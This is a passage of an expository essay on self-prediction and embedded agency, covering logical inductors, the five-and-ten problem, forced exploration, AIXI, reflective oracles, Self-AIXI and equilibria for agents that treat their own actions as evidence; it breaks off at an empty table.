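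This may not really be trust in oneself, because the theorems concern sentences about the output of a certain program and do not require the reasoner to know that it is that program. The reasoner might come to rely on the program's later prices much as it would rely on any other program with a good record. One important difference is that its traders can see its own prices each day without calculating them, but might never have time to calculate another reasoner's. This is enough for accurate self-prediction, but not for what people usually mean by self-knowledge.

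The sentences also describe what the program outputs when it runs as written. If someone damages the computer running it, the machine's credences may no longer be the prices that the theorems are about. The theorems therefore don't apply to cases like the drug LSQ, in which something other than reasoning changes an agent's beliefs. A reasoner in the physical world would have to estimate the chance of such interference separately, using evidence about its hardware.

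Self-trust applies to an agent's later beliefs but not necessarily to its later actions, as counterfactual mugging shows. To trust its later choices, an agent would need something like the tiling theorems of Demski and colleagues, which require strong assumptions. Building a decision-maker on top of a logical inductor brings further problems. For example, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that an agent that sometimes acts at random to learn what its options lead to may do something disastrous, and that its random actions may be less predictable than its deliberate ones.

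## Predicting a choice while still making it

A logical inductor can form accurate credences about what a program will output, even if the program consults those credences. An agent that relied on one to make decisions would therefore have credences about its own choices before making them. Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, who argued for this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi, think an agent should not have such credences while it is still deciding. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. For example, when a woman is choosing between red and white wine with dinner, a friend who knows her tastes may be 70% confident that she will order the red, but on this view she should not have any such credence herself until she has made up her mind.

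*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives an example that makes this view attractive. A man who has come into some money says he will probably gamble it away at the track. He agrees that saving it would be better, but he insists that he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Something is wrong with his attitude, because he is speculating about a matter that is his to decide. But his mistake seems to be letting the prediction replace a decision. If he asked his sister to look after the money because he expected to gamble it away, he would be using the same prediction sensibly.

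### The argument from betting

Spohn's argument, like the Dutch book arguments, assumes that a credence is a betting rate, the fair price of a bet as a fraction of what it pays. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs it with numbers like these. Suppose the woman prefers the white wine by 4 units of utility, and someone offers her a bet that she will order the red. If the bet costs 10 and pays 15, she can gain 5 by taking it and ordering the red, which outweighs the 4 she loses on the wine. If it costs 4 and pays 6, she can gain only 2, so she refuses.

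Each bet costs two-thirds of its payout. If they were bets on rain, she would want both if her credence in rain was above 2/3 and neither if it was below. But her willingness to bet on her own order depends on how much she can gain, not on the odds. So she has no betting rate for her order, and Spohn concludes that she has no credence about it either.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues differently. Suppose the woman prefers the red, and someone offers her a bet that pays 10 if she orders it. She now has four options, since she can order either wine with or without the bet. At any price below 10, her best option is to take the bet and order the red, so her betting rate for ordering the red is 1. If this is also her credence, she is certain that she will order the red.

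Levi holds that an option is not available to someone who is certain that she won't take it. The white wine would therefore not be available to her, and neither would the worse option in any other choice. Principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this result, Levi denies that she should have a credence about her order. He grants that having one would not be incoherent, but he thinks it would not help her decide.

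Rabinowicz objects that she would pay such a high price only for the bet *combined with* ordering the red. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to swerve and accelerate, but who should not be willing to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Similarly, if the woman has any doubt that she will order the red, she should not pay 10 for a bet that pays 10. Levi replies that she can have no such doubt, because the combination is one of her options and she will carry it out if she chooses it.

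Levi seems right about the combination, but then the price she would pay shows only which wine she prefers, not how confident she is that she will order it. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, make a similar point about Frank Ramsey's theory, which defines credences by the bets people would choose. A bet on what someone is now deciding to do adds a reward to one of her options, so Ramsey's theory can't give her a credence about that choice, though other theories can.

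In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the assumption that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might still be awake and panicking at 5 a.m. The bet would change his chance of falling asleep, but he has a credence about it all the same. Hájek adds that Levi himself gave up the assumption when objecting to Dutch book arguments.

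### Whether a deliberating agent needs such credences

Denying these credences has awkward consequences. Suppose that this afternoon the woman gives a credence of 1/2 to ordering the red tonight, and knows she will be deliberating about it at seven. If she will have no credence at seven, she can't satisfy the Reflection principle now, because there is no later credence for her present one to match. Hájek also points out that her credence would vanish when she began to deliberate and reappear when she finished, without any evidence causing either change. Credences about other events would be missing too. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he couldn't have a credence about whether she will worry.

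To soften the view, Rabinowicz suggests that perhaps the woman has the credence when she thinks about herself as an observer would, but can't use it when she is choosing. This would explain how she could remember all her evidence about her habits and still be unable to use it.

Spohn also argues that an agent doesn't need credences about her own options. To choose well, she only needs to know what each option would lead to and how much she would like the result. Hájek replies that some decision theories do use such credences. In a model by Brian Skyrms, an agent starts with a credence in each option and uses these credences to calculate how good the options are. She then raises her credence in those that look better than her current mixture of options, and repeats the process until her credences settle. Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory also needs a credence in each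 act. This is because it uses the probability of each outcome given an act, and the usual formula for that divides by the probability of the act. Rabinowicz thinks the theory could avoid the division by treating the conditional probability as basic.

In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), James Joyce argues that a deliberating agent can create her own evidence about what she will do. Her beliefs about her present options are so closely tied to the causes of her actions that this evidence can outweigh any earlier evidence. For example, the woman may have ordered red on nine evenings out of ten, but once she firmly intends to order white, that record is very weak evidence of what she will order tonight.

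Liu and Price think that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs some states that Levi would call intentions. Joyce also accepts that a rational agent who is still deciding may ignore evidence about what she is likely to do, which seems to be the most important point. The woman can have a credence about which wine she will order, but this credence doesn't give her a reason to order that wine.

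### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that bases its choice on facts about its own behaviour can make a surprising mistake. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant describe, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about how much money it gets. It knows its own program and the program that describes its environment. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

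It seems that no such proof could exist. But let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The agent's proof system can carry out the following reasoning:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. The agent will find it and take the $5.
3. It will then get $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It will not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of S is also true.
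5. So if there is a proof of S, then S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this last claim can also prove S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Since the agent doesn't take the $10, the statement "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in the logical sense, so the agent has not proved anything false. The statement "if it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. The mistake is to treat such a statement as information about what *would* happen if the agent acted differently. More thought won't correct this, because the agent's own choice makes the statement true.

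The problem can also arise for an agent that doesn't take the $10 by default. Demski and Garrabrant consider one that searches for proofs about what its options lead to, shortest first, and takes the better option. It does well in this simple environment because the proof that taking the $10 yields $10 is very short. But if a more complicated program describes the same environment, that proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly changes, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

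Agents that use probabilities can have similar trouble. If an agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10, and the formula for the probability of an outcome given that act becomes 0/0. Uncertainty about whether its hardware will work avoids the 0/0 but can still mislead the agent. Suppose an agent would take the right path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. A damaged agent would probably do many other harmful things, so the agent expects a disaster given that it goes right, and it always chooses left. Its expectation may be accurate for a broken agent, but it needs to know what would happen if it went right while working properly.

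People don't seem to have this difficulty. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may even think she would have to be blind to do so. This prediction is strange, but it does no harm because it concerns the worse option.

### Forcing the agent to experiment

An agent that faces similar choices many times could learn what each option leads to by trying it. Under forced exploration, the agent takes each option with at least a small probability, ε. If ε is 0.01 and the agent faces the five-and-ten problem 10,000 times, it will take the $10 at least about 100 times and find that it gets $10 each time.

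The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is to add a rule that if the agent is too sure it will take some action, it takes a different one.

Even then, an action may have different results when the agent takes it unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants someone who would never steal. A candidate who steals only as a rare, random experiment may get the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or doesn't think one anomaly is worth punishing. The candidate would learn from such experiments that stealing is beneficial. But if he made a habit of it, the interviewer would recognize this and turn him down.

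### Algorithms that consult their own predictions

Scott Garrabrant has described several algorithms that use a logical inductor to predict their own outputs. Each day, an algorithm outputs either "left" or "right". Since the algorithm is deterministic, its output that day is a mathematical fact, and the inductor has a credence about it. P(left) is the inductor's credence that today's output will be "left".

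The simplest of these algorithms outputs "left" if P(left) is below 1/2, and "right" otherwise. As in the case of the woman and the gym, P(left) tends to 1/2. The algorithm then behaves much like a coin toss, although it is deterministic. It might go left for a very long stretch, and the share of days on which it goes left need not converge. But that share comes arbitrarily close to 1/2 again and again, and the same is true on any easily computed selection of days. If the threshold is 0.8 instead, the algorithm behaves like a biased coin that lands on "left" 80% of the time.

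Now suppose the algorithm plays a game in which going left always wins and going right wins half the time. It could compare the inductor's credence in winning given "left" with its credence in winning given "right", and choose the direction with the higher credence. But it may then never go left. If the inductor's credence in winning given "left" is close to zero, the algorithm always goes right, and no trader can profit by correcting the inductor, because bets about what happens given "left" never pay out. Whether the algorithm learns to go left depends on which logical inductor it uses.

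Garrabrant therefore adds forced exploration. If P(left) is below ε, the algorithm goes left, and if P(right) is below ε, it goes right. Otherwise it chooses the option with the better chance of winning. It now goes left often enough for the inductor to learn that going left always wins, and it converges to going left with probability 1 − ε. It can't go left every time, because the inductor would become nearly certain that it will go left, and the algorithm would then go right. If ε is 0.01, it wins 99.5% of the time.

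In another version, the algorithm explores in the same way but otherwise goes left with the probability the inductor gives to having gone left, given a win. Suppose P(left) is 1/2. The chance of winning is then 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and the chance of having gone left, given a win, is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. So the algorithm would go left two-thirds of the time, and a credence of 1/2 would be too low. In general, if P(left) is q, the algorithm goes left with probability 2q/(1 + q), which is greater than q unless q is 0 or 1. The exploration rules exclude both extremes, so this algorithm also converges to going left with probability 1 − ε, without ever comparing its options directly.

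Garrabrant was not fond of forced exploration, but he considered it the best available remedy for agents that never learn what their other options lead to. Exploration is hard to phase out. If ε shrinks to 0 at a rate that is easy to compute, the algorithm may never explore on some easily described list of increasingly rare days, and the inductor may stay wrong on those days. Garrabrant says that a more careful design can explore on a share of all days that shrinks to 0, provided it still explores infinitely often on every easily computed list of days.

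### Predictions that make themselves true or false

An agent whose predictions affect its behaviour needs predictions that remain accurate once it has made them. Let r(p) be the chance that an event will happen if the agent gives it a credence of p. The credence is accurate if r(p) = p, in which case p is called a fixed point of r.

Suppose confidence makes a student slow to start an essay, so that her chance of finishing on time is 0.9 − 0.5p, where p is her credence that she will. If she ignores this effect and adopts a credence of 0.9, her real chance is only 0.45. If she then adopts 0.45, her chance rises to 0.675. If she keeps revising in this way, her credence approaches 0.6, the only fixed point, since 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Her predictions tend to defeat themselves, but a prediction of 0.6 is accurate. The woman who goes to the gym exactly when she doubts that she will go has no fixed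 point, because her chance of going drops from 1 to 0 when her credence reaches 1/2.

A self-fulfilling prediction can have several fixed points. Suppose a smoker has an 80% chance of quitting if she thinks she is at least 50% likely to succeed, because she then makes a real effort, and a 20% chance otherwise. A credence of either 0.8 or 0.2 is accurate if she holds it. She can't choose between them on the evidence, but she has an obvious reason to prefer 0.8. The agent that takes the $5 is in a similar position to a smoker who has settled on 0.2, since its belief about the $10 leads to behaviour that never contradicts that belief.

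As Demski and Garrabrant point out, someone who can predict an agent may be able to control her by choosing which accurate prediction to tell her. A doctor could make the smoker fail by telling her she had a 20% chance of success, and the prediction would be accurate. But the smoker may be able to decide beforehand how she will respond to predictions. If she resolves to make the effort whatever anyone tells her, the only accurate prediction is 80%. She could also resolve to defy every prediction, and then nobody could tell her an accurate one. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) discusses the related claim that it is not always possible to predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random.

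### Learning to make predictions that come true

An agent usually doesn't know how its predictions will affect what happens, so it has to learn this from experience. In *Introspective Forecasting*, Michael (2015) worked out when this is possible. In his model, a forecaster observes the state of the world and announces a prediction, which becomes part of that state. The world then changes according to a fixed rule that the forecaster doesn't know, and the prediction is correct if it matches the result.

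Michael first proved that reliable prediction can be impossible. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a bank will fail or survive. If she predicts failure, the government rescues the bank and it survives. If she predicts survival, the government does nothing and the bank fails. She is wrong every time, whatever method she uses. An environment like this can exist whenever the world can respond differently to two predictions and both predicted outcomes are possible. This is the diagonal argument again, except that the world only has to receive the prediction, not calculate it.

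A forecaster's highest possible accuracy is the probability that she meets a state in which at least one prediction would come true if she announced it. If she meets such states 80% of the time, she can be right at most 80% of the time.

Learning to reach that limit is harder than ordinary learning, because a mistake doesn't reveal the right answer. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get 40% of the vote, and the candidate gets 45%. It doesn't follow that the pollster should have said 45%, since that announcement might have led to a result of 50%. Michael's solution resembles a randomised trial:

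1. During training, the forecaster announces predictions at random and observes what follows each one.
2. She uses these observations to learn a model of how the world changes.
3. When she meets a new state, she tries every possible prediction in her model and announces one that the model says will come true.

Michael proved that this works if the rule by which the world changes is itself learnable, which means that an efficient method can learn to predict the next state from examples. But the model has to be very accurate. If there are L possible predictions, a proportion 1 − α of states have one that would come true, and the forecaster will accept an extra error of ε, then the model's own error should be at most

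ε(1 − α)/L.

With ten possible predictions, 80% of states predictable and an extra error of 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.8/10, or 0.4%. Training time also has to grow at least in proportion to L, because in the worst case only one prediction would come true and the forecaster has to find it by trial and error.

The forecaster doesn't always need to understand the world this well. If the feature she is predicting never changes, she can predict it without knowing anything else. But Michael also proved a partial converse. If a modest number of features together determine the whole state, a forecaster who could learn to predict any of them could also learn the rule by which the world changes.

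When several predictions would each come true if announced, Michael's method picks the first in a fixed order. He suggests that future methods might choose among them at random, so that a forecaster couldn't use her choice to manipulate the outcome. Choosing at random would make sense for a pollster, but the smoker should not decide at random whether to believe that she will probably quit.

Two of Michael's assumptions are doubtful for an agent that is predicting itself. The first is that the world responds only to what the forecaster announces, so her random announcements are good evidence of how it would respond to her considered ones. But the security guard's interviewer responds to the reasons behind an action, so random experiments would mislead a candidate. The second is that the rule by which the world changes stays the same. For an agent predicting itself, that rule includes how the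 agent responds to its predictions, so learning may change the rule.

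## Agents that include themselves among their hypotheses

Michael's forecaster learns how the world changes by watching it. If she is part of that world, she also has to learn how she changes. An agent could do this by including itself among its hypotheses. It would start with some credence in each way that it and its surroundings might develop, and conditioning on experience would then favour the hypotheses that predicted best. This works only if one of the hypotheses is true. But a true hypothesis has to describe an agent whose choices depend on all the hypotheses, including that one. It took researchers more than twenty years to find a large and interesting set of hypotheses that includes a true description of the agent using it.

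### AIXI

The usual model of an ideal learning agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments. An environment ν gives the probability of each percept e after any history h and action a. AIXI predicts its next percept with a weighted average of all its environments:

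ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) × ν(e | h, a).

Here w(ν | h) is AIXI's credence in ν after the history h. AIXI starts with credence 2^(−K(ν)) in ν, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long therefore starts with 1,024 times the credence of one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. AIXI then conditions on each percept and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, assuming that it will choose optimally later.

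AIXI's list contains every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can print lower bounds that rise towards each probability, although nobody may be able to tell how close they are. The average ξ is also lower semicomputable, but AIXI's choices are not. To choose between two actions, AIXI has to know which has the higher value, and rising lower bounds never show this, because the action with the lower bound so far could still overtake the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that an environment containing a second AIXI is therefore missing from the first one's list.

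AIXI has no hypotheses about its own actions because the environments it considers describe only percepts. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter studied a variant called joint AIXI, which predicts its actions and percepts as a single sequence. This variant is not lower semicomputable, so its hypotheses still do not include its own behaviour, and it never learns to predict some sequences of actions and percepts.

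Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes two programs that have each other's code and play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If each program simulates the other, neither simulation ever finishes. Even if they had another way to predict each other, they could not both be right, because whichever was about to lose would switch its coin.

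### What a grain of truth guarantees

An agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the process that really produces its experience has positive prior probability. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993. Let μ be the true process, w its prior probability, and ρ the agent's average over all its hypotheses. Since μ is one of the processes in the average, every history h satisfies ρ(h) ≥ w × μ(h), and so

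log(μ(h)/ρ(h)) ≤ −log w.

The expected value of the left-hand side is the sum of the agent's expected prediction errors at every step, each measured by the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the agent's. The total error is therefore limited, however long the agent predicts. If the true process had a prior probability of one in a million, the total would never exceed about 20 bits.

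In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about predictions of the whole future. With probability 1, the largest gap between the agent's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to 0. The process being predicted can be unstable, and it can include people who are still learning or the agent itself. If it includes the agent, the agent eventually predicts its own later learning correctly.

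Kalai and Lehrer applied this to repeated games in which every player sees all the moves. If each player chooses the strategy that is best according to her own beliefs, and those beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only her own strategy.

The guarantee covers predictions about what actually happens, but not about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent convinced that any change in its behaviour would be disastrous. It never changes, so it never finds out that it is wrong, even though it predicts its actual future accurately. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's account of AIXI, likewise notes that even if AIXI's predictions converge, it may not behave like an agent that knew the true environment from the start.

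### Nachbar's theorem

Kalai and Lehrer gave an example of a list that works. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, and then defects permanently. The list also includes the strategy with no chosen round, which defects only after the opponent has. A player who expects her opponent to start defecting in round 10 may do best to start in round 9, and this strategy is also on the list.

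A larger list often lacks the best response to it. Adding the missing strategy changes the other player's beliefs, and therefore her best response, which may now be missing too. Adding that strategy changes the first player's beliefs, and so on. Ending this process requires a list that already contains every best response to itself.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that no list can have all the properties one might want. His theorem covers repeated games such as matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does badly if her opponent can foresee her action. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate it, no list of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once:

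- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The list includes simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the names of the actions swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the list includes a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed minimum probability.
- Each player can find a nearly best response to her beliefs on the list.

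The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies, with a deterministic learner who wins when the coins match. If her strategy is on the list, so is a variation that works out her next move and plays the opposite. She loses every round against an opponent who uses this variation. She would win every round if she had learned to predict him, so the list contains at least one strategy she can't learn. This is the diagonal argument again, with the opponent as the contrary program.

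### Reflective oracles

The solution that researchers eventually found lets the players randomise by consulting a reflective oracle, the imaginary device that also led to a version of the procrastination paradox. Given a program M and a fraction p, the oracle answers the question "Is the probability that M outputs 1 greater than p?" with 1 for yes or 0 for no. M may toss coins and may consult the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues require the answers to obey the following rule:

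- If the probability is greater than p, the answer is always 1.
- If the probability is less than p, the answer is always 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of each answer.

Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, and the program would never output 1. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2, and the program behaves like a fair coin. If the threshold were 0.8 instead, the program would output 1 with probability 0.8, by the same reasoning.

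A logical inductor's credence in a sentence about its own price only approaches the right value over many days, while the oracle is exactly right from the start. The contrary program can't make the oracle wrong, because the oracle never reveals an exact probability. A program can narrow down its own probability as closely as it likes by asking about one fraction after another, but it can't confirm that it has found the exact value, because it can't tell a random answer from any other.

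It isn't obvious that such an oracle could exist, because each answer can change the behaviour of programs that other questions are about. For a finite set of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one does by turning the problem into a game. (They assume that each program asks only questions in the set, and only a limited number of them.) The proof has four steps:

1. Give each question (M, p) a player who chooses 0 or 1. Her chance of choosing 1 will be the oracle's chance of answering 1.
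2. Pay her p for choosing 0. For choosing 1, pay her an amount whose average is the probability that M outputs 1.
3. She then prefers 1 if that probability is above p and 0 if it is below p, and she is indifferent if they are equal. This is the oracle's rule.
4. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, and the players' chances in that equilibrium define the oracle.

M may query the oracle about itself, but a player's payoff in a game depends on what everyone does, not directly on her own probability of choosing 1. The game therefore includes extra players whose payoffs force them to choose 1 with the same probability as she does. To cover all programs at once, the original proof uses a more abstract fixed-point argument, which shows that an oracle exists but not how to compute its answers.

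An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions with a single question. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, and the agent values these amounts at 1 and 0.75. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₁ and u₀ are the utilities of the two actions, and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. Here it is 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. This agent avoids the mistake in the five-and-ten problem only because its designers have already specified what each action would lead to. The method works even when the results depend on other agents that are asking about this one. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, so in matching pennies each chooses heads half the time.

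### A list that contains its own users

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles in 2016 to build a list of strategies with a grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues extended and corrected this work. The list contains every strategy that a program can carry out with one particular oracle, including all those that an ordinary program can carry out. One strategy in the list serves as a prior over the whole list because, for each member, it gives every sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the member gives it. The list also contains a best response to that prior, since a program can use the oracle to compare actions. Each player can therefore hold beliefs that allow for all the others, even though the others are reasoning about her in the same way.

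Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the list because the list violates his third condition. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle about the tth program and then does the opposite of what that program would do. This strategy differs from every deterministic strategy on the list at some step, so none of them can replace it.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised another difficulty in 2001. Rational players of matching pennies randomise only if both actions look exactly equally good. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts, exact ties almost never occur, and the players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their list doesn't allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to produce exact ties. This answers the objection, but it makes the theorem a doubtful guide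 to real players, because nobody can fix their payoffs so precisely.

The players also have to share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this is hard to justify for separate people, though they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. They find the assumption more sensible for self-prediction, because a single agent can use the same oracle to think about itself and its surroundings.

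### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action by searching through everything it might do later. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced this search with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a list of policies it might be following, as well as AIXI's list of environments. It predicts its next action with a weighted average of these policies,

ζ(a | h) = Σ ω(π | h) × π(a | h),

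where ω(π | h) is its credence that it is following policy π. It conditions these credences on its own past actions, as an outside observer would. It then takes the action a that maximises

Q(h, a) = the expected discounted reward of taking a now and acting as ζ predicts from then on.

Self-AIXI therefore improves on its predicted behaviour one step at a time. Its improved actions become part of its history, so ζ learns to predict further improvements, and the agent comes to choose as though it had planned ahead.

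Suppose Self-AIXI can buy a ticket for $1 today, and tomorrow can either exchange it for $3 or throw it away. AIXI would buy the ticket because it would plan to exchange it. Self-AIXI first predicts what it will do tomorrow. If it predicts a 50% chance that it will exchange the ticket, buying is worth $1.50 − $1 = $0.50. It buys the ticket, exchanges it the next day, and becomes more confident that it will do so again. But if it predicts only a 20% chance, buying is worth $0.60 − $1 = −$0.40, so it doesn't buy. It then never has a ticket to exchange, and may never learn that its estimate was too low.

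Catt and colleagues proved that the expected difference in value between Self-AIXI's policy and AIXI's tends to 0 in every environment on the list. They had to assume that Self-AIXI's own policy is on its list of policies, since otherwise ζ might never learn to predict the agent's actions. They left the choice of list to future work. Their proof also requires the policy to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this condition holds for any pair of lists.

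Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to supply the missing list of policies. If Self-AIXI's list contains every policy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, it also contains Self-AIXI's own policy, because a program can use the oracle to compare the values of Q. This result also holds when the environments can consult the oracle. They did not address the "reasonable off-policy" condition.

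*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) recommends that Self-AIXI explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε. One can then prove, without the unjustified assumptions, that it becomes nearly optimal. In the ticket example, Self-AIXI would occasionally buy a ticket at random, exchange it, and so correct its prediction about itself.

Catt and colleagues also ran a small experiment comparing approximate versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. Self-AIXI did better in three and equally well in the other two. This suggests that self-prediction can be a practical substitute for search, though the approximations are too far from the ideal agents to test the theorem.

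They also concluded that Self-AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This adds little to the convergence theorem, because the measure depends on the programming language used to define simplicity. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, for any version of AIXI, some language gives it a score close to 0, although other agents could score close to 1. Under another language, an agent that does nothing has almost the highest score.

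### When the agent's own action is evidence

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. It learns which policy it is following from its actions, and which environment it is in from its percepts. But sometimes an agent's actions are also evidence about its environment. For example, if a program might be playing against a copy of itself, its own move is evidence about its opponent's move.

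Meulemans and colleagues therefore propose embedded Bayesian agents, whose hypotheses they call universes. A universe λ gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so it describes the agent, the way it learns and everything around it. When the agent takes an action a, it first conditions on that action:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

where ρ is the average over all universes. It uses these new credences to predict the next percept, and conditions again when the percept arrives. It chooses its actions by a form of evidential decision theory. Spohn and Levi would object that a deliberating agent shouldn't have credences about its own choices at all.

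The agent has to give every action a nonzero probability. If it were certain that it would not take a particular action, the formula would divide 0 by 0, as it does for an agent that is certain it will take the $5. Meulemans and colleagues call this requirement a grain of uncertainty.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how such an agent reasons. Two copies of the same program play each other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose an agent gives a credence of c to the hypothesis that its opponent is a copy, which will do whatever it does. Otherwise it thinks that its opponent chooses independently and cooperates with probability q. Suppose also that it thinks itself equally likely to cooperate under both hypotheses, so its choice doesn't affect c. Then

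- cooperating is worth 2 × [c + (1 − c)q];
- defecting is worth 1 + 2 × (1 − c)q.

The expected payoff of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it is more than 50% confident that its opponent is a copy, whatever q is. A causal decision theorist would defect even if she were certain that her opponent was a copy, because her choice doesn't cause her opponent's.

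The agents can become more confident by playing repeatedly. Meulemans and colleagues consider two agents that care only about the current round and start with a credence of α that they are identical. Let m be the prior probability that an agent would defect in every round so far. If both have defected every time, two copies would have done this with probability m, and two independent agents with probability m². The credence that they are copies is then

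c = α / [α + (1 − α)m].

Suppose α is 0.2. Before the first round, m is 1 and c is 0.2, so both agents defect. If m has fallen to 0.2 after three rounds, c has risen to about 0.56, and both start to cooperate. They then cooperate forever, because each further round of identical play makes them more confident. But m may never fall far enough. If the prior probability of defecting forever is 0.1, agents that start with an α of 0.05 will always defect.

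Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but it does not determine the value of α. There are also far more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

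### Subjective embedded equilibrium

Players in a Nash equilibrium treat one another's strategies as fixed, so two copies that play a single prisoner's dilemma must both defect. Meulemans and colleagues define a different equilibrium for agents that treat their own actions as evidence. A set of policies and beliefs is a subjective embedded equilibrium if

- each agent's policy is the best one by its own beliefs, given what each of its actions would tell it about the others;
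- each agent's beliefs give the true probabilities of everything that might actually happen.

If the agents always cooperate, defecting has probability 0, but their beliefs must still specify what would follow from it. Meulemans and colleagues define this conditional belief as a limit. Suppose each agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. Each agent then believes that if it defects, its opponent will too. This conditional belief stays the same as ε shrinks to 0, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Both agents cooperate, as they expected to, and the equilibrium holds.

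Meulemans and colleagues proved that the agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games where everyone sees every move, provided their beliefs contain a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty. If the agents see no connection between their own choices and other agents' choices, they come close to a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

An equilibrium of this kind can rest on a false belief. Two strangers whose choices are unconnected might each be convinced that the other will always match their choice. Both would cooperate, so neither would ever defect and discover the mistake. Meulemans and colleagues therefore also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents know how their policies are really connected and use the same method to judge what would happen if one of them acted differently.

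The agents still need a list of universes that contains the one they are in. Meulemans and colleagues build such lists with reflective oracles and with a new device, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that programs on its own list of hypotheses can use to make their predictions.

### What a computer could run

These constructions differ in how much computation they require. A program can approximate a quantity without giving any bound on its error. For example, a program can guess whether another program will halt by running it and answering "no" until it halts, then "yes" from then on. The guess is eventually correct and stops changing, but if it is still "no" after a million years, we can't in general tell whether it will change. A quantity is limit-computable if a program's guesses converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close they are at any given time.

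| What a program can do | Examples |
|---|---|
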